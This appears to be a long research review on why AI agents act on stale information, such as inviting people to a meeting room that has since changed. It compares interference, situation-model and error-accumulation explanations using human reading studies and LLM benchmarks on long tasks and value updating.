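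The main prediction is that agents will succeed when they are shown the new value and fail when they have to look for it. The clinic booking task built by Kadu and colleagues allows this comparison. If the calendar sends a notice that names Room 7, the agent should invite people to Room 7. If the agent has to reopen the calendar to see the change, it should usually invite them to Room 4, the old room.

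Under the updating-cost explanation, the number of earlier rooms should not affect the error rate once the agent has seen the current room, whereas the interference explanation predicts more errors as old values build up.

Reminding the agent that the room may have changed, without naming the new room, should help to the extent that it gets the agent to open the calendar. Once the agent has read the entry, it should need no further help.

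Two versions of the explanation make different predictions about when agents will check. If agents weigh the effort of a check against its benefit, they should check more often when more time has passed, the value changes often, a mistake would do more harm, or checking takes less effort. If agents check only when something prompts them to, these factors should not make much difference. Without a prompt, agents would skip a check even when it took no effort and a mistake would do serious harm.

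Under the updating-cost explanation, the logs should also show that in most failures the agent didn't read the calendar between the colleague's change and the invitation. If agents often read "Room 7" and still send people to Room 4, the explanation can't account for those errors.

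## The situation-model explanation: agents keep a record but no model of the present

Suppose the agent does reopen the calendar, reads "Room 7" and sends a correct invitation. Earlier in the task, it ordered a projector for Room 4 and told a visitor to take the north stairs, which lead to Room 4. It changes neither arrangement, so the projector and the visitor still end up in the wrong place. According to the situation-model explanation, this happens because the agent holds a set of separate statements, and correcting one leaves the others unchanged.

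The way agents store information makes this plausible. In a history that only grows, the calendar reading and the projector order are separate entries. The agent chose Room 4 for the projector because the review was there, but the order contains only the room number. To correct the order, the agent has to find it, recognize that the room number came from the old calendar entry, and work out what to change. It has to do this for every arrangement that depends on the room, and usually nothing in the task prompts it to.

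One objection is that people also take in text a sentence at a time and still form a picture of the situation. A language model might build such a picture whenever it processes its history, even though the harness stores only text. So the explanation has to claim that, whatever picture the model builds, when one fact changes the model often fails to update the facts that depend on it. Research on reading is useful here because it covers both how people make such updates and how they fail to.

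### What readers keep besides the words

Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) reviewed 15 years of this research in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*. In one experiment they describe, published by Bransford, Barclay and Franks in 1972, people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Many later believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. People rarely made this mistake when the turtles had rested beside the log, even though the only change was again from "them" to "it". A fish that swims beneath turtles on a log also swims beneath the log, so in the first case both sentences describe the same situation, which people had remembered better than the sentence itself.

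Readers also access current facts more easily than past ones. In an experiment by Carreiras and colleagues, people read about a woman named Marta who either was currently an economist or had been one in the past. They then recognized the word "economist" faster when it was her current job, although the word was equally far back in the text in both versions.

Combining facts into one situation can reduce interference. Radvansky and colleagues had people memorize sentences such as "The potted palm is in the hotel" and later recognize them. People were slower if they had learned that the palm was in several places, because each place was a separate situation and the situations interfered with each other, but not if they had learned that several objects were in the same place. The interference and situation-model explanations therefore overlap, since an agent that failed to combine its facts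 about Thursday's review would also have more separate entries interfering with each other.

### Five things to keep track of

The most detailed account of how readers do this is the event-indexing model, which Zwaan, Langston and Graesser (1995) proposed in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*. In this model, readers treat each event as a unit and connect it with earlier events along five dimensions.

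| Dimension | What the reader tracks | In the calendar case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the event happens relative to others | The projector has to arrive before the review |
| Space | Where it happens | Room 7 |
| Causation | What brought it about | A leak closed Room 4 |
| Motivation | Whose goal it serves | The team wants to show its design on a screen |
| Protagonist | Which people and things take part | The attendees, the visitor and the projector |

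According to Zwaan and Radvansky, a reader builds a small model of the clause being read, then links it to the relevant parts of a larger model of everything so far. They call this linking "updating". It is easier when the new event shares more dimensions with what the reader already has. Readers don't keep the whole larger model active, but they keep cues to the parts they expect to need, such as a character's unfinished goals.

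Readers find it harder to recall information about a character's goal once the character has achieved it. If the same is true of people's own plans, someone who has already ordered a projector may also forget to move it.

People's models also leave a lot out. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers track locations unless someone asks them to or the location matters to the story. In one experiment, readers recognized the word "pushpin" faster if the character might step on the pin, even before she did. Readers who learn that somebody pounded a nail don't routinely infer a hammer. It would therefore be unfair to expect an agent to work out every consequence of a room change, but it is reasonable to expect it to catch the ones that affect whether the meeting can take place.

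### Changing part of the model or starting again

The event-indexing model suggests that people change only the dimensions of their model that a new event affects. Event segmentation theory, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues developed, gives a larger role to forming a new model. *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity* explains that, under this theory, people keep a model of what is happening now and use it to predict what comes next. When the activity changes and the predictions fail, people perceive that a new event has begun and form a new model.

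Evidence supports both kinds of updating. Readers who typed their thoughts while reading a long story mentioned a dimension, such as place or time, more often when it had just changed, even in the middle of an event. They also mentioned dimensions more often at the start of a new event, even dimensions that hadn't changed. So they seem to have made small updates as they read and broader ones at the start of each event.

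The evidence on jumps in time is harder to interpret. In 1983 Anderson, Garrod and Sanford compared stories that skipped a short time, such as ten minutes during a film, with stories that skipped six hours. After the long jump, people took longer to answer questions about characters who belonged to the scene, such as the projectionist, apparently because they had stopped keeping those characters in mind. But Zwaan found in 1996 that "an hour later" made earlier events about as hard to retrieve as "a day later", even when the scene could easily have lasted an hour. Any noticeable gap may be enough to weaken the connection to earlier events.

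Some of the best-known evidence comes from studies of people walking through doorways. Radvansky and Copeland (2006), in *Walking Through Doorways Causes Forgetting*, found that people had more trouble remembering objects after moving to a new location, especially the object they had with them. This fits the idea that people start a new model in each room. Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin (2011), in *Walking through doorways causes forgetting*, extended the work from virtual environments on large displays to smaller displays and a real building.

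However, McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues (2021), in *Doorways do not always cause forgetting*, tried to reproduce the doorway effect in virtual and real settings and did not find a general effect. They doubt that it survives even slight changes to the method. What readers do at the boundaries of events is stronger evidence for wholesale updating than the doorway effect.

Both kinds of updating are risky for an agent. If it changes one fact at a time, it may miss the projector, and if it starts again, it may lose the list of attendees, which is still correct. Summarizing a long history is similar to starting again, but a harness does it when the text reaches a certain length, not when the world changes. A summary written just before the meeting moves could keep Room 4 on record as the location after the move.

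### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

Readers who have learned of a change can still feel the effects of the old fact. The classic demonstration is an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues from 1998, which Steiner (2011) describes in *Individual differences in updating information during reading*. Mary meets her friend Joan at a restaurant, they chat for half an hour, and Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. The versions of the story differ in an earlier passage about Mary:

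- In the consistent version, she loves junk food.
- In the inconsistent version, she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years.
- In the qualified version, the story mentions the vegetarian diet but makes clear that it doesn't apply. Either Mary has given it up, or Joan invented it as a joke.

People read the sentence about the cheeseburger fastest in the consistent version, more slowly in the qualified version, and slowest in the inconsistent one. The qualified version gave readers reason to expect that Mary might eat meat, but the mention of the diet she had given up still slowed them down.

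The slowdown in the qualified version favours the view that anything in the current sentence automatically reactivates whatever in memory resembles it, whether or not it is still true. On this view, "cheeseburger" brings back the vegetarian diet because both concern what Mary eats. Other psychologists argued that readers actively search for meaning and keep their situation model up to date, in which case the explicit correction should have removed the slowdown.

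A later experiment by O'Brien, Cook and Guéraud used an irreversible change. In one version of the story, a couple decide to keep an old oak, but lightning strikes it and they have to cut it down. In the other, they simply decide to cut it down. Readers of the first version were still slower to take in that only a stump remained.

The result is not settled. Zwaan and Madden argued in 2004 that the original stories had confounds, and with revised stories they found support for the view that readers work from the current situation. A follow-up that tried to correct the weaknesses of both sets of stories also fitted that view, but didn't rule out reactivation. The effect is also modest, since people only paused over the cheeseburger, which is much less serious than sending a projector to the wrong room.

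The conditions that remove the slowdown may be more useful for thinking about agents. Guéraud, Harmon and Peracchi gave readers as many sentences about a character's new trait as about her old one, and the slowdown disappeared. Rapp and Kendeou (2007), in *Revising what readers know*, found that a single sentence could be enough if it gave a reason. Their character Albert has a messy room. Readers kept the impression that he was sloppy when told that he did care about his room, but dropped it when told that he had moved in only the day before.

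Steiner points out that these stories never called Albert sloppy, so some readers may not have formed that impression. Kendeou, Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by going back to Mary, whose doctor now tells her to eat meat because she lacks vitamins. That one sentence also removed the slowdown, but the old diet stayed active in readers' memory until the story added two more sentences of explanation. In Steiner's own experiments, a causal explanation helped skilled readers, while less skilled readers still slowed down, so a correction that works for one language model might not work for a weaker one.

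### The fire and the empty closet

Old information can also change what people conclude. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) had 64 students read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. Two groups read in the fifth message that a storage closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. One of these groups learned in the sixth message that the closet had been empty, and the other learned it in the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

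The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay. Both groups that had read about the paint and gas referred to them more often than the control group did, without showing that they had accepted the correction. Earlier work with similar messages had found that people remember the correction when asked about it directly.

Students who received the early correction relied on the paint and gas just as much as those corrected later, even though they had almost no time to draw conclusions before it arrived. They must therefore have gone back to the discredited report when they needed an answer, rather than relying on conclusions they had already drawn and failed to revise. An agent could go wrong in either way, by placing a new order based on the old room or by leaving an old order in place.

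Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, found that people kept using the discredited information when it explained the fire, but not when the messages mentioned it only in passing. Giving them another plausible cause reduced the continued influence effect more than simply denying the first one. People apparently prefer a discredited explanation to having none. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people relied less on retracted information after a detailed warning about the effect, but still relied on it.

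Richter and Singer (2017) count both corrected news and conflicts with a character's earlier traits as occasions for updating a situation model. The closet never held any paint, so the belief that it did is false rather than outdated. The experiment is still good evidence that people can know that a statement no longer holds and reason from it anyway.

### When an old memory helps

Wahlheim and Zacks (2018), in *Memory guides the processing of event changes for older and younger adults*, propose a theory in which old information can help as well as harm. When people see something familiar, they recall the earlier occasion and use it to predict what will happen. If something has changed, the prediction fails, and the error prompts them to update. The conflict may hurt their performance at first, but they can then store the old event, the new event and the change between them as one connected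 memory.

*Remembering change* describes experiments in which people watched films of a woman's activities at home on two different days. She might take water from the refrigerator on the first day and milk on the second. Later, people had to recall what she did on the second day. Overall, having seen her do something different on the first day helped them, and it helped more when they were aware of the change. But if they had noticed the change while watching and could not recollect it at the test, their memory of the first day interfered. The old memory helped or hurt depending on whether people could still connect it with the new one.

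Making the old event more prominent can also either help or hurt memory of the new one. In *Adult age differences in event memory updating*, younger adults who predicted the old ending just before they saw the new one later recalled the new one better. Older adults who did so were more likely to mix in details from the first film. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* reports a similar trade-off in experiments with word pairs: recalling the old word while studying the new one helped people link the two, but it also made the old word compete more strongly with the new one.

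### Should an agent delete old values?

On the situation-model explanation, an agent that deletes "Room 4" as soon as it learns of Room 7 loses information it may need later. Deletion would be the right response if interference were the whole problem. But suppose the agent removes the old calendar reading and later comes across its order for a projector in Room 4. Without a record that the review was ever in Room 4, the agent has nothing to connect the order with the review, so the order looks like an unrelated fact about another room.

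Keeping the old value is only worthwhile if the agent can tell that it is old. Two separate notes, one for each room, would leave the agent like the viewers who had seen both films and forgotten the change. A single note could record that the review is in Room 7, that it was in Room 4 until step 12, and that it moved because of a leak. The agent would then have the new value, its link to the earlier arrangement and the reason for the change. A reason also helped readers stop thinking of Mary as a vegetarian.

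A written note has one advantage over human memory: the link between the two rooms can't fade as long as the note stays intact. But a language model may still give weight to "Room 4" because the words are in the note. Whether the link is worth that risk depends on the task. There is little reason to keep the old value of something that nothing else depends on, such as a progress counter.

### What agents should do if this explanation is right

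Agents should find implied changes harder than stated ones. After a message that the review is now in Room 7, the agent has to replace one value. After a message that builders have closed Room 4 until Friday, it has to connect the closure with the review, conclude that the review can't take place there, and look for the new room. The second message should cause more errors even if both are equally long and recent. A message that rules out the old room without naming another may be especially difficult, if language models resemble the people who went on blaming the paint when they had no other explanation.

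The explanation also predicts that agents will state the new fact but plan from the old one. For example, an agent may answer "Room 7" when asked where the review is, then confirm the delivery of a projector to Room 4, the old location. Researchers have since tested language models on dependent changes of this kind.

This pattern alone wouldn't rule out interference from "Room 4" in the old order. A better test uses a consequence that has no old value in the context. Suppose Room 7 has eight seats, twelve people have accepted, and the agent had no earlier reason to think about seating. If the agent knows both numbers and still sends the invitation without raising the problem, interference can't explain the failure, because no earlier statement about seats competes with the right answer.

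Repeating "Room 7" just before each action should help with the invitation but do little for the seating. Asking the agent to list everything that depends on the room should help with both, because the agent then has to work out what the room affects, which it would have done unprompted if it had a good situation model.

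## The long-task explanation: errors accumulate whatever the agent believes

Suppose the agent that sends people to Room 4 also misspells an attendee's address and attaches last month's agenda. According to the long-task explanation, we don't need a theory of memory to explain the wrong room any more than the misspelled address. Any of the task's many steps could go wrong, and one that did happened to involve a fact that had changed.

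Even rare errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without an error in only 37% of attempts. Facts also have more time to change during a longer task, such as when a colleague moves a meeting, so outdated beliefs would become more common even if agents handled changed facts as well as any others.

Long inputs themselves make models perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes tests of five models on maths, coding and question answering with increasing amounts of text in the input. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when the relevant evidence came directly before the question. An agent might therefore misuse "Room 7" in a long history even if the history mentioned no earlier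 room.

An agent also makes no memory error when the calendar changes and nobody tells it. It does fail to reopen the calendar, but a defender of the long-task explanation can count that as another omitted step, like forgetting an attachment.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The simplest version of this explanation assumes that an error is equally likely at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption fitted data from METR, an organization that measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a person would need. If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, its chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

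If the failure rate is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives ratios between a quarter and a sixth. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports.

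Zhao argues that METR's data can't show whether the failure rate changes during a task, because they don't include the same task at two lengths. If some tasks are hard throughout and others easy throughout, successes at longer lengths come mostly from the easy tasks. The failure rate then appears to fall with length even if it is constant within every task. A rate that rises during each task could produce the same apparent fall.

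Zhao therefore gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower when the whole task was twice as long. The models had done no extra work by then, so accumulated errors can't explain the difference. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop, although for one model they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words).

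### The horizon residual

If long tasks fail more often anyway, a low success rate on a long task isn't evidence of any special weakness. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose measuring how much failure is left after allowing for this. The experimenter divides the task into stages, each with its own test of completion. The same agent then attempts each stage separately from a checkpoint at which the earlier stages are already complete. If its chance of passing stage $i$ is $q_i$, the predicted success rate for a task with a fixed sequence of stages is

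$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i$$

The agent also attempts the whole task from start to finish, which gives $P_{\text{observed}}$. The horizon residual compares the two:

$$\Gamma_H = \ln \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

For example, suppose a task has 30 stages and the agent passes each one 98% of the time. The predicted completion rate is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. If the agent completes only 30% of its full runs, the residual is $\ln(0.55/0.30)$, or about 0.6. Ordinary errors account for about 45 of the 70 failures in every 100 runs, leaving about 25 unexplained.

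Measuring the residual takes many runs. Under Peng and colleagues' approximate formula, 100 trials of each stage and 100 full runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.93. With only 20 full runs, the interval would include zero. They warn that the formula understates the uncertainty when the stage trials and the full runs use the same tasks.

A positive residual shows that the full run went worse than the separate stages predicted, but not why. The agent may have damaged its own files, struggled with the longer text, lost track of the goal or relied on an outdated belief. To find the cause, the experimenter has to make one change, such as clearing the history at intervals, and measure again. The residual can also be negative, for instance if the agent repairs its earlier mistakes during a full run.

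The result also depends on what the checkpoint contains. If it contains the current room, the stage trials involve no stale belief, and any stale belief in the full run adds to the residual. But if it preserves the agent's old calendar reading, the agent can fail in the stage trials too. Those failures lower the predicted success rate along with the observed one, so the residual could be close to zero even though the agent often uses the wrong room.

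Peng and colleagues found no study that had carried out their whole procedure. One of the closest, *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models on 100 chains of related software bugs. On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the code already contained the developers' correct fixes for the earlier ones, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. The agents began each bug with an empty conversation, so outdated readings in their context can't have caused the drop.

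The success rate for whole chains hardly changed. It was 20.0% when agents worked from correct code and 17.0% when they worked from their own. Treating the first figure as the prediction gives a rough residual of only 0.16. The residual is probably small because a chain counts as a failure after one failed fix, however many more follow. Failed fixes can therefore do a lot of damage to later work without adding much to the residual.

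### More steps or more text?

A task with more steps usually produces more text, so it is hard to tell whether the steps or the text causes performance to decline. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the two with nine models, 10,664 runs and four kinds of artificial task. In three of these, the model kept track of account balances, followed a variable through repeated reassignments, or applied a series of edits to a short string. Mittal presented the same instructions in three ways and measured how much the odds of success fell each time the number of instructions doubled.

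| How the model received the instructions | Fall in the odds of success per doubling |
|---|---|
| One per turn, with the full history | 36% |
| One per turn, with a shortened history | 50% |
| All in one message | 33% |

Shortening the history made the decline steeper, and putting everything in one message made no clear difference. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the decline. But shortening the history also removed earlier work the model may have needed, so the comparison doesn't show that long text is harmless. A more direct test would add irrelevant text while keeping the number of steps the same.

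The design also doesn't rule out interference as an explanation. When a model tracks a variable through repeated reassignments, each extra step leaves another old value in the text. The number of steps and the number of old values therefore increase together, and separating their effects requires the tests that hold text length fixed. Strong models' performance declined most gradually on this task, which is some evidence against interference in those models.

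A geometric law best described the decline in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Under this law, a model with per-step reliability $r$ completes $H$ steps with probability $r^H$. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, though the law assumes it stays constant. Mittal also projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from a mean reliability of 0.61, but the law gives $0.61^8$, or about 2%.

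The fourth task was closest to an agent's work. The model had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to inspect one at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links and 13% with 16. If its error rate per link had stayed constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16. These were small or fairly old models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

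### How one error leads to the next

A model's own mistakes can also make later steps harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model received a word and added its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of text length, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with correct ones or with a chosen share of wrong ones.

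Even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that longer text itself lowers accuracy. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. But even these models became less accurate as the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

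Errors also cluster in more realistic work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs on software, terminal and biology tasks. For the software and terminal runs, they had labels marking each step as correct or incorrect.

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
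| Software | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These figures don't prove that one error causes the next. Tasks vary in difficulty, and a hard one would produce several wrong steps in a row even if the errors were independent. However, AI judges that read the runs traced many later errors to earlier ones. By their count, errors that didn't stem from earlier ones made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third.

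How much damage a first mistake does seems to depend on feedback. Software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake, often because a failing test exposed the error. Terminal agents solved it in only 19% of such runs, although they noticed their mistakes more often. Rahman and colleagues describe the findings on recovery as directional because they come from smaller samples.

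*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that errors carry over, because it compares the same later task from two starting points. Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own earlier code than when they started from the developers' code. The disadvantage disappeared when the agents' code had passed all earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task. Unrepaired errors, rather than the amount of earlier work, apparently made the later tasks harder.

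The analysis by Rahman and colleagues may undercount stale beliefs, so its low figures don't show that such beliefs hardly matter. Memory faults made up only 1.2% of the 6,967 mistakes, and the judges never used the category for missing a change in the environment. However, the judges often disagreed about such fine categories, and they could have recorded a stale belief as a false assumption. The study also counted a step as wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, so trusting a calendar reading after a silent change may not count as a mistake.

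### Will more capable models solve the problem?

If stale beliefs are only one kind of accumulated error, making models more reliable should remove most of these beliefs. It could also let models complete much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues show that a model with constant accuracy $p$ per step can complete about $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to 50%. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the achievable task ten times as long.

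METR found in 2025 that the length of tasks that agents could complete with 50% reliability was doubling about every seven months. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Larger models had also largely overcome the effect of text length in that task, and reasoning had removed self-conditioning.

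But the dictionary in that task never changed. A model could add thousands of numbers correctly and still not reopen a calendar. Greater accuracy helps an agent carry out its plan, but it doesn't give the agent a room number it never looked up. More capable agents might look more often, and experiments with silent changes test whether they do.

Stronger models didn't clearly cope better with their own errors in the tests by Jin and colleagues, either. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the best at fixing bugs when it started from correct code, but its success rate fell by 39% when it had to build on its own fixes, which was about the average drop. Peng and colleagues expect better models to reduce the residual, but they argue that scaling doesn't directly address damaged files, planning or recovery. They would accept a residual near zero as evidence that a more capable system had overcome the problem.

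The models behind these results limit what they can show about the newest agents.

| Test | Models tested include |
|---|---|
| Running total, with edited histories (Sinha and colleagues, September 2025) | Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Running total, in a single turn (Sinha and colleagues, September 2025) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Steps against text length (Mittal, 2026) | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 |
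| Chains of bugs (Jin and colleagues, July 2026) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Software and terminal runs (Rahman and colleagues, September 2026) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 |

All of these models came out before September 2026. Later models may do better on any of these tests, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

### Why short tasks are the better test

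The argument about silent changes doesn't fit well with the rest of the long-task explanation, because a silent change can cause a mistake without any errors accumulating. An agent that was never told about a change hasn't forgotten anything, but it would make the same mistake in a task with only two steps. For example, if it read the calendar and a colleague then moved the meeting, it would send the invitation for the old time.

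Short tasks therefore give the clearest test. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time should fail about 5% of five-step tasks. If it sends people to the old room in half of the five-step tasks where the room changes, but almost never errs in five-step tasks where it doesn't, the number of steps can't explain the difference.

If the agent picks the wrong room only because errors accumulate over a long task, it should sometimes pick a room that has nothing to do with the meeting. It should also make as many mistakes with facts that stayed the same as with equally demanding facts that changed. Moving the change from step 12 to step 3 should have little effect on the error rate if the task stays the same length. The other explanations all predict that errors will concentrate on facts that changed, or on whatever depends on them.

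## Do old values cause the errors, or does the length of the text?

Each time a colleague moves the design review to a different room, the agent's history gets longer and contains one more outdated location, so either the length or the outdated locations could cause more mistakes. Most experiments that try to separate the two use language models that have no tools and receive the whole history at once.

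### A stream of updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a list of updates, each of which assigned a new value to a category. The instructions named the categories to follow, and a question at the end asked for the current value of each. A very small input in this style might contain the following list:

> visual art: mosaic; landform: canyon; tools: saw; landform: delta; visual art: fresco; tools: chisel; visual art: collage; tools: wrench; landform: fjord

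The correct answers are collage, fjord and wrench. The real inputs had up to 46 categories with 3 to 400 updates each, in mixed order, so the longest contained 18,400 updates. The model only had to copy the last value given for each category.

Wang and Sun tested about 35 models available in May 2025, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. With 46 categories, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

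$$A(N) \approx a - b\,\log_{10} N$$

Here $A(N)$ is the share of categories the model gets right after $N$ updates to each, and $b$ is the accuracy it loses with every tenfold increase in $N$. A model that loses 30 percentage points between 3 and 30 updates would lose about 30 more between 30 and 300. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates, the large ones were still fairly accurate, but all but one of the medium-sized ones had fallen to about zero.

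The wrong answers changed as the updates accumulated. With few updates, models mostly gave a value from just before the correct one. With more, they gave much older values. In a later version of the paper, Wang and Sun describe the errors drifting back to the first few values in each category. Under the heaviest loads, models also gave values that had never appeared in the list, or no value at all.

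Most of this fits the interference explanation, which predicts that some wrong answers will be values much older than the previous one. The shape of the curve also fits, because under the simple choice rule for competing values, accuracy plotted against the logarithm of the number of old values follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle. But every added update also made the text longer, so this first experiment can't rule out length as the cause.

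### The same text with fewer questions

To hold length constant, Wang and Sun kept all 46 categories in the text, with either 125 or 350 updates each, and varied how many categories the model had to report. Accuracy again fell logarithmically, this time with the number of categories requested. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but was right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46.

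Length can't be the only cause of this decline, because the text was equally long throughout. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of old values either, since their number also stayed the same and only the number of questions changed. Giving 46 answers at once may be harder than giving two for reasons unrelated to outdated information.

The result for two categories is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the interference explanation. Each of those categories had at least 124 old values in the text, and Llama 4 Maverick still found the current one. Old values seem to have seriously reduced accuracy only when the model had to handle many categories at once.

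In a companion experiment, Wang and Sun varied the number of categories in the text and asked about all of them. The curves nearly matched those from the fixed-length version, even though the text grew with the number of categories. Therefore, adding thousands of updates to categories the model didn't have to report made little difference.

### Longer values and grouped updates

Wang and Sun also lengthened the values by joining several words into one string, with 20 updates per category. When the length increased from one word to ten, every model's accuracy fell below 40%, and at forty words nearly all were close to zero. Wang and Sun conclude that more updates, more categories and longer values all use up a single limited capacity, which they compare to human working memory.

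A simpler explanation for the effect of longer values is that the model had to reproduce each string exactly, so one wrong word made the whole answer wrong. If it got each word right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce a ten-word string 35% of the time and a forty-word string 1.5% of the time. These figures are close to the observed ones, even though the calculation assumes no competition between old and new values.

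In another version, the list gave every update to one category before moving on to the next. Models' accuracy stayed nearly perfect as updates were added, then fell abruptly to almost zero. Larger models in the same family handled more updates before this collapse. The dataset's page, *PI-LLM Bench*, posted by giantfish-fly, puts the collapse at 50 to 100 updates per category for most models with fewer than about 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The input was by then less than 25,000 tokens long, far below those models' limits.

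Grouping the updates changes only their order, so length can't explain why a gradual decline became a sudden one. The position of each category's last update might explain it. In a mixed list, that update usually comes near the end of the text, but in a grouped list, the last update to the first category comes before all the updates to the other 45.

### Model size and the size of the context window

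Wang and Sun summarized each model's results in an interference endurance score, which is the area under its accuracy curve when the number of updates is on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{score} = \int A(N)\; d(\log N)$$

A model that stays accurate for longer gets a higher score. Among 30 models, larger ones tended to score higher, while the size of the context window, the most text a model can take in, made no detectable difference. Model size and window size together accounted for 26% of the variation in scores. Among 19 models with windows of about the same size, the rank correlation between model size and score was 0.67. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token did no better than ordinary models of similar total size, and often did worse.

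The lack of any relation between context window size and performance shows that a model that can accept more text doesn't necessarily keep track of changing values better. This isn't evidence that length is harmless, because every model received the same lists.

### Telling the model to forget

People can deliberately discard items they no longer need, so Wang and Sun tried to get models to do the same. They inserted one of several messages into the stream, usually near the end:

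- an instruction to forget all earlier updates to a particular category
- an instruction to pay close attention to the updates that followed
- an announcement that one session had ended and another was beginning
- a request to work out which part of the text mattered before answering

None of these helped much. The instruction to forget raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates and lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. When models answered wrongly, many now gave a value from just before the instruction, as if the instruction had drawn attention to the values it was meant to cancel.

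Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a fake exchange with a question about the current values, a made-up answer, and a new request to follow the updates that came next. When the exchange came 120 updates before the end, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The old values were still in the text, so the model must have given them less weight once they seemed to belong to a finished task. Accuracy still declined as updates accumulated.

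Reasoning before answering didn't help either in three of four comparisons between a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than DeepSeek-V3 once there were more than 12 updates per category. Models could correctly state that the answer was the last value and still give an earlier one. However, the reasoning models often reached their output limit, so Wang and Sun could test most of them only up to about 100 updates.

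### Changing the old values while holding length constant

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of old values in a text without changing its length. They reassigned one variable several times and filled the remaining lines with unrelated text. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when nothing overwrote the variable, and its accuracy fell as old values replaced the filler. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. Larger models tolerated more old values before their accuracy fell, but Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o all made some errors with 64 old values in a 320-line text, and none in texts of the same length without overwrites.

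Guo and colleagues also took 120 inputs that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong and gave the earlier assignments different variable names, so the old values no longer belonged to the variable in the question. The values and their positions stayed the same. The model answered these versions correctly, which is strong evidence that the old values caused the errors.

Qwen's internal state still contained the current value when the model answered with an old one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the value from that state. On inputs where Qwen gave an old value, the classifier assigned the current value an average probability of 85%, compared with at most about 6% when they trained it on shuffled labels.

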